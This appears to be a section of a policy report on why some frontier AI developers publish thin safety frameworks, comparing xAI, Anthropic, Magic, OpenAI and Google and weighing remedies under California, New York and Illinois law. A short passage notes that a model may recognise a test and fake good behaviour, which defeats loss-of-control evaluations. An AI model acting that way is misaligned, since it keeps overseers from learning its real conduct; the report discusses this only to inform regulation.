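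AI Lab Watch concluded in 2025 that xAI had too few safety staff to do much, and probably wouldn't have done much with more of them. Later evidence mostly supports that view. xAI did have a shortage, but it seems to have resulted from the company's priorities.

### Anthropic and Magic

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it published two frameworks of very different quality at about the same time. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group that tracks broken safety promises, reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy, where California could not enforce them. The staff who wrote that policy could have written a detailed legal document, so the thin one can be explained by fear of liability but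 not by a lack of expertise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He was explaining why Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause alone, and he did not think the company had actually made unreasonable judgments. His account suggests a problem that hiring more evaluators would not solve, since they might only have found the danger sooner.

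Anthropic has many of the provisions that take few resources. Its public archive, *Previous goals* (2026), lists safety goals that the company has completed or changed. One entry, for stronger internal testing of safeguards, had a target date of January 2027 and is marked as completed in October 2026. A company that keeps such a record can still weaken its promises, but outsiders can see what changed.

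The tests are much less decisive for Magic, the coding start-up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives it 0% for a risk officer and for internal audit, and 10% for saying that an internal team will build evaluations. Those zeros would suggest indifference at a large company, but a start-up's internal auditor might sit next to the people she audits and report to the same founder. Magic's engineers probably have the skills to run automated hacking tests, since they build coding models, but we can't infer from this whether they could test for biological risks. Magic didn't revise its framework during the study, so there is no withdrawn promise to examine. Before deciding whether to help or penalize such a company, an official would have to ask who is on the internal team and what they have tested.

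### Capacity as a choice

A trucking company can't excuse faulty brakes by saying that it employs no mechanics, and critics can similarly argue that an AI developer able to pay for a training run at the EU's threshold could also pay for evaluators. Such a run costs about $14 million, and the largest developers spend far more. A team of ten evaluators might cost £6.6 million a year, on the estimate given earlier.

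xAI had 14 months between signing the Seoul commitments and releasing Grok 4. In that time it recruited engineers in one of the world's most competitive job markets. On this view, "we cannot" means "we did not budget for it", and an official who accepts the excuse lets the company profit from its own neglect. She also gives other companies a reason not to hire evaluators, since an empty safety department would earn them an exemption.

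This objection is convincing for rich companies with long notice, but less convincing for others. If the whole field has only a few hundred specialist outside evaluators, a rich developer that hires 20 of them mostly takes them from someone else, and new specialists take time to train. A company that needs six months to recruit a team and three more to build its first good test will miss a six-month deadline, even if it starts on the first day with unlimited money.

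For some risks, nobody has a good test. xAI wrote in August 2025 that robust tests for loss of control were hard for it "and its industry peers", partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. AI Lab Watch, which is harshly critical of xAI, agrees that no existing benchmark gives much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, because a model could fake good behavior. xAI could not have obtained such a test by spending more on hiring.

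But xAI still chose what to write. Its February draft admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". In August it presented the MASK limit as its criterion for accepting the risk, though MASK measures lying under instructions, not whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. The limit is also loose because evasions don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%, with evasions and similar answers making up the rest. A model could pass by lying 49% of the time and evading most of the other questions.

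A developer can also benefit from lacking an evaluation method. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Uncertainty about whether the model had this ability was at least as good a reason to apply the safeguards as to omit them.

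An official can partly distinguish inability from unwillingness by asking what a developer did between learning of the duty and missing the deadline. A developer that advertised jobs, made offers and approached outside evaluators has a good claim to inability, even if nobody accepted, while one that did none of this chose to go without the expertise. Records of these efforts would be harder to fake than a safety framework, though a company could still advertise jobs at salaries no specialist would accept.

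### Competition as a rival explanation

Some critics think the main cause is competition, which the distinction between "cannot" and "will not" leaves out. They argue that a laboratory may have the staff to test its models and sincerely want to be careful, but lose too much if it is the only one being careful. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate the cost. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the pause by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead".

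In a simple example, two laboratories each decide whether to delay a launch for testing. If both delay, each earns 8, and if both launch, each earns 5. If only one launches, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each earns more by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and earn 5, although both would earn 8 by delaying. A fine of 4 for launching without tests makes delay the better choice for both. If the law covers only one of them, that laboratory delays and earns 2 while its rival launches and earns 10.

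Several frameworks openly depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. If each company measures itself against the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, answers that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage.

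Haste may also explain some missing evaluations at well-staffed companies. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then said that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google clearly had people who could evaluate the model and write up the results.

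Competition can therefore explain rushed launches and withdrawn pauses. It is a poor explanation for missing inexpensive provisions, such as naming a risk officer, which would not delay a launch. It also only partly excuses Grok 4's missing model card, since xAI's main rivals usually published cards and stayed competitive. And a start-up without a biologist would still lack one if every competitor agreed to slow down.

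### The cost of each mistake

If an official treats an unable developer as unwilling, she fines it for lacking staff it can't find. As in the earlier model of the company's choice, the developer will then produce better paperwork or withdraw its product. Other developers learn not to admit what they can't do, so the official also finds out less about which requirements are beyond them.

If a regulator treats an unwilling developer as unable to comply, she gives it more time. The developer can sell an untested model in the meantime, and it has no reason to use the extra months to hire evaluators. Competitors that paid for evaluators on time see that they could have saved the money.

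An official can mistakenly fine a developer that is unable to comply or give more time to one that is unwilling, and which mistake is worse depends on the model. If the model is far behind the frontier, an extra year to comply may do little harm, while a fine could put a useful company out of business. If it is one of the most capable models, extra time could expose the public to a danger that nobody has measured. Suppose the mistaken fine does 30 units of harm and the mistaken extension does 60. The official should then grant more time only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the developer is unable to comply.

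Her decisions also affect who asks for more time. Suppose ten developers have thin frameworks, and four are unable to comply while six are unwilling. In the first year, the four and one of the unwilling developers ask for more time. Four in five requests are genuine, so granting them all is reasonable. The other five unwilling developers notice, and the next year all ten ask. Only four in ten requests are then genuine, and the same leniency does more harm than good. She can keep helping the four only if she asks for evidence that the other six would find hard to produce.

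## Fitting the duty to the developer and supplying the missing expertise

When officials are fairly sure that a developer can't comply, they can excuse it, give it more time, lend it experts, demand evidence that legal drafting alone can't produce, keep its model off the market, or make it pay for any harm. Three American states have adopted some of these remedies since 2025 and dropped others, but it is too early to measure the effect on safety.

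### Limiting who is covered

A government can avoid collecting empty paperwork by exempting companies that can't do the required safety work. California's SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, and a training run that size costs about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier.

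The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes two tiers of duty. Every company above the compute threshold must report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but lawmakers raised it to address opponents' objections.

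New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amended version that replaced this test with California's thresholds. Illinois uses the same thresholds in a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

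| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue that triggers the framework duty | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework due from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
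| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's lower tier suits a developer without specialists, because reporting facts such as a release date doesn't require expertise in biology. But a revenue test, like the EU's definition of a small company, can miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales, which would have to file only the short report in California. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would instead cover developers that exceed the same compute threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

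The main objection to any such line is that a small company can also produce a dangerous model. It can do this by distillation, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law doesn't. Training also becomes more efficient over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. Training would then cost roughly $9 million, and none of the three states' laws would cover the developer.

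Modifying a model costs even less. A start-up could download an open-weight model and spend $50,000 retraining it to answer questions about pathogens that it used to refuse. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, since the compute count includes later fine-tuning. Even if the law did apply, the start-up's revenue would be far below $500 million, so it would not be required to have a framework.

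Officials can update the thresholds. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. That definition would cover the start-up, but the start-up would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and it may not know how. The government would probably need to offer a cheap screening test.

### Giving developers more time

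SB 53 took effect three months after California's governor signed it. Illinois allowed almost 18 months before the first frameworks and audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes this period as time for the AI safety community to build the auditing expertise the law will require.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly specialists can train. Suppose there are 300 outside evaluators, all busy, and their number grows by a quarter each year. If 15 developers each need 12 more people, the field must add 180. It would add 75 in the first year and 169 by the end of the second, so a two-year deadline would still be slightly too short. A published deadline may speed up this growth, because it gives people a reason to train. Deng and colleagues found that staff used expected laws to argue for budgets before any enforcement began.

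More time helps only if companies use it, and without checks along the way, a company can do nothing for 17 months and then turn to its lawyer. A regulator could ask for evidence of progress, such as job offers after three months, a contract with outside evaluators after six and a trial test after nine. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on the Illinois law, similarly recommend considering a trial audit before the law requires one.

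Companies keep releasing models while a duty is still years away, and lawmakers can cancel it before it starts. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, to give what an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final version does not require audits.

Growing companies also need time after they cross a threshold. The Illinois law gives a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, much less than the nine months the company in the earlier example took to recruit a team and build its first good test. But a company can usually anticipate reaching $500 million in revenue, so the deadline is harsher on a company that buys or merges with a frontier developer than on one that grows steadily.

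### Supplying the missing expertise

#### Templates

A template costs almost nothing to share. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from EU rules, which from SB 53 and which from neither, so a newcomer can see what the law requires and what METR has added.

The template also gives an example of a definite commitment. In the August version, a model reaches one cyberattack threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must be able to stop most attackers from stealing such a model's weights before it develops one. Before release, it must also set up identity checks for customers who want the advanced hacking abilities.

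METR's November version leaves some of the reasoning to the developer. It lists points during training at which the developer will run quick tests, including every doubling of effective computing power, followed by a bracketed note where the developer is supposed to justify these points. An engineer who can write that justification has probably learned something about testing, but the framework will also look finished if a lawyer deletes the note and keeps the list.

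METR warns that the safeguards in its example may be too weak for their thresholds, and says it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copies the text unchanged is therefore promising safeguards that METR doesn't vouch for. The simplified food-safety tables were safer to copy, because experts had already established which measures were enough for a butcher's shop. Even tailored advice has limits, since the only demonstrated result of SaferAI's help to G42 was a better document.

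#### Sandboxes and public computing

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. The regulator also explains how the rules apply. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, borrowing the idea from clinical drug trials. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI, with priority for start-ups and small firms.

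Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that there is little research on whether sandboxes work. Studies link them to higher investment in financial start-ups, but policymakers report mixed effects on competition. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms they admit, whereas simpler advice services can reach many more. Ahern also doubts that AI companies will find the EU's version attractive. Regulators can't relax the rules for participants, companies may worry about confidentiality, and a company that completes the program gets no presumption that its product complies.

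The AI Act's sandboxes are mainly for developers of high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. A regulator who knows employment law can tell these developers what the Act requires, but a sandbox for developers of frontier models would also need experts on severe risks, such as virologists, and a secure place to run dangerous tests.

SB 53 itself contains a plan to supply capacity. It sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, with staff to train and support its users. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the plan depends on lawmakers funding it. The cluster could help an academic tester or a start-up that can't afford to run a large test, but a company without biologists would still have nobody to write the test questions.

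#### Shared evaluators and tools

One expert team can serve many developers. Suppose a good biological-risk test costs $3 million to build and $300,000 to run on one model. Ten developers that each build their own pay $33 million, while ten that share one pay $6 million and need only one team of biologists instead of ten. A government team could also draw on secret information about past attacks. But if a shared test misses a danger, it does so for all ten developers.

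ARI wants government examiners to check every covered developer from the start, because it sees no healthy market for independent verifiers. Some teams would test models, and another would continuously monitor each company's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff monitor the largest banks. Private verifiers could take on part of the work later, one area of risk at a time, once an official certifies that enough of them are competent. ARI expects that the government could retain the expertise, but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

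These examiners would judge developers' work but not do it for them. If the same experts designed a company's tests and then assessed the results, they would be marking their own work. A government that wants to both help developers and inspect them therefore needs separate teams, which is difficult with so few specialists.

Shared software can make the routine parts cheaper. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners about safety for open models. Safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which makes them more expensive to use. The problem is worst for developers who build on open models, because most rented closed models come with some filters. François and colleagues argue that lowering these barriers can be a powerful way to improve safety alongside regulation. Mozilla,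 which campaigns for open AI, helped fund and host the meeting, but the point about cost doesn't depend on whether open models are safer. A developer with a better filter still won't know what the model could do for someone who removes it.

#### AI systems that do safety work

AI agents may do some of the safety work that a developer lacks the staff for. They could write test software, run it thousands of times and search for questions that get past a filter. A company that can't hire safety researchers might one day pay by the hour for agents with comparable skill.

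Agents can reduce a failure most easily when people already know how to measure it, because the agents then have a score to improve. A developer without biologists has no reliable way to score whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody would have to judge whether a laboratory procedure in the model's answer would work, and if an agent gave a confident but wrong verdict, a company with no expert to check it might believe it. Good results from agents on small models at a well-staffed laboratory wouldn't show that a company without safety researchers could get the same benefit on a frontier model.

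### Requiring evidence that text alone can't supply

Officials can ask for evidence that exists only if somebody did the work, such as test logs, an outside auditor's findings, or the name of the qualified person who ran the test. The EU requires companies to give risk staff appropriate resources, which is much easier to check when a company must also show who its testers were and how much time they had.

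California and New York instead cut their requirements. SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and lawmakers removed requirements to disclose testing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's original law required developers to detail their testing procedures, name senior staff responsible for compliance and hire an outside auditor every year. The amended law requires a framework modeled on California's and no audit. These cuts made compliance easier for every developer, especially for those that would have had no tests to describe.

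Illinois kept the audit requirement, and the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill read before the governor signed it, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe the audit's methods. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether its senior safety staff have real power, which could expose a governance committee that never meets.

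An audit of this kind can catch invented tests at little expense. Suppose a framework promises ten tests and the company ran only six. An auditor who picks three of the ten at random and asks for their complete records has an 83% chance of picking at least one that the company never ran.

The audit is much weaker against boilerplate, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the law lets the developer write its own framework. If the framework promises only to "consider biological risks as appropriate", the auditor may have to report that the developer did so. ARI would let private verifiers help check whether a developer follows its framework, but would leave it to the government to decide whether the framework is good enough and to set minimum standards. A minimum standard might require, for example, that people with experience of handling pathogens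 design the biological tests.

Auditors also need a reason to be strict. The Illinois bill forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. ARI proposes routing fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting the share of income a verifier can earn from one developer, and rotating verifiers. Once the market is mature, the government would also assign each developer a second verifier. The rotation and income rules might be impossible to follow at first because there are few competent auditors.

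Requiring developers to name a qualified person could help, as a similar requirement has worked elsewhere. In Massachusetts, authorized planners certified pollution plans, and a planner who signed a bad one risked her authorization as well as her client's reputation. ARI would have each AI developer name an officer responsible for its framework. This would make clear whom to blame, but the officer wouldn't have to know anything about evaluations. There is no such license for AI evaluators, and a state that wanted one would first have to decide who is competent to examine the candidates.

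### Treating inability as a reason not to deploy

A pharmaceutical company needs clinical trials to sell a new drug, even if it has no one to run them. It must hire a firm that can, find a partner or give up. Because every drug maker needs approval, demand for firms that run trials is steady. A similar rule for AI would bar a developer from releasing a model above some level of capability until competent people have tested it for severe risks.

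New York came close to such a rule. Its original law forbade large developers to deploy a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendment removed the ban. Even under the original ban, a developer that couldn't test its model might not have known whether the risk was unreasonable. To cover developers that can't test, the rule has to put the burden of proof on them, so that a missing test counts against release.

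New York and Illinois have requirements that resemble a license. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A legislature could also require the statement to include proof of qualified testers, which would make registration a modest test of ability.

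Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how bad the possible harm is. Suppose a three-month delay costs the company and its customers $50 million. If the model could cause a $1 billion disaster, the delay is worthwhile only if testing would lower the chance of that disaster by at least 5 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, such as a serious epidemic, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can estimate these chances well, which is why reasonable people disagree about the rule.

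A ban on releasing untested models would also hurt competition, because the largest laboratories already employ evaluators and their smaller rivals would face the longest delays. If shared evaluators could test 30 models a year and developers submitted 45, the evaluators would be deciding which companies could compete. A regulator could reduce the harm by guaranteeing a test within a fixed number of weeks and by letting companies release a restricted version while they wait, such as one that blocks biology questions and is available only to known business customers.

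The rule also needs criteria that developers can meet. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and a company that doesn't know what it is missing can't hire for it. ARI proposes that each framework state in advance the conditions for stopping, and that deployment halt while a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Orders under a separate emergency power that ARI proposes would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

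No developer has a reliable test for loss of control, so a strict bar would stop every frontier release, including those of the best-staffed companies. Some people think that would be the right result. Officials who disagree will have to accept weaker evidence, and they should say so openly, because otherwise their approval would itself become compliance theater.

### Liability for harm

A government can make developers pay for the harm their models cause instead of judging their safety practices in advance. In theory, a company that expects to pay will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and paperwork won't save it money unless courts accept the paperwork as a defense. Liability can also cover the small developers and modifiers that the state laws leave out.

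The state laws make little use of this remedy. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. The Illinois bill does not let private citizens sue under it. Victims can still rely on ordinary law. ARI would ensure that complying with its federal rules gave developers no immunity, which matters because American courts came to treat employers' grievance procedures as a sign that the employers had obeyed discrimination law.

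However, a developer that can't measure its risk may not respond to liability. Suppose its model has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and $3 million of testing and safeguards would remove that chance. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so a developer that knew the odds would spend the $3 million. A developer with no evaluators might guess that the chance is 1 in 10,000, estimate its expected loss at $100,000, and spend nothing. Multiplying the damages by ten would raise that estimate to $1 million, which is still less than the safeguards cost. A developer might also guess too high and withdraw a harmless model.

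Knowing the odds may not be enough either. If the developer is worth $200 million, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year even at the true odds. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would have to pay the rest and would want to inspect the model first. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and hardly any exist for catastrophes caused by AI. Insurers would need to hire the same scarce evaluators.

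Liability can discourage testing. If courts punish a company more severely for ignoring a known danger than for failing to discover one, a cautious lawyer may advise against a test whose results would become evidence against the company. Making companies pay for harm regardless of what they knew removes this problem, but it also makes careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

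### One mid-sized developer

A hypothetical developer with 900 employees sells AI assistants for programmers and offices. Its revenue is $350 million in 2026 and, if growth continues, will be $525 million in 2027. It spent about $210 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it in two months. It has six security engineers who can test whether the model helps hackers, but nobody on staff who can tell whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

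For now, California requires only the short report from this developer. It becomes a large developer in January 2028, when all three states will require a framework, and it must arrange its first Illinois audit from the end of March. If it sells the model in the EU, the AI Act's evaluation duties probably apply at once, because the model is far above the EU's compute threshold.

| Remedy | What changes for the developer | What is still missing |
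|---|---|---|
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | It writes no framework until 2028, so it has less reason to produce boilerplate | A biological-risk test |
| More time | It can recruit biologists before a framework is due | Protection for the public if the model is already on sale |
| METR's template | It gets a list of steps and examples of thresholds | People who can measure the thresholds |
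| Sandbox | It learns which rules apply | Biologists, unless the regulator has some |
| Shared evaluators | It gets a competent test within weeks | Staff who can act on the result |
| AI agents | Its hacking tests become more thorough, and it can automate public biology benchmarks | Someone to judge whether dangerous answers would work |
| Evidence requirements | It can't pass off a benchmark score as an expert test | A way to run the expert test |
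| Bar on untested models | It can't release the model on the strength of a document | Quick access to testers |
| Liability | It has a reason to seek advice if it suspects a danger | A way to estimate the danger |

Some of these remedies, such as a bar on release and a shared testing team, work much better together. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer $5 million. If officials bar the release until the model is tested, and the company needs nine months to recruit a team and build a test, it launches seven months late and loses $35 million. If a shared team can start when the model is ready, takes six weeks and charges $400,000, the bar costs the company about $8 million. If the shared team is available but there is no bar or other penalty, the company saves that $8 million by skipping the test.

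If the shared team's test shows that the model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, the security engineers could probably build a filter in a few weeks, but they would need the biologists to list what it should block and then try to get past it. In the meantime, the company could offer the programming assistant with biology questions blocked, once the biologists had checked the block. The company would also have a good reason to hire its own biologist, because the shared team may be busy with another developer's model when the next version is ready.
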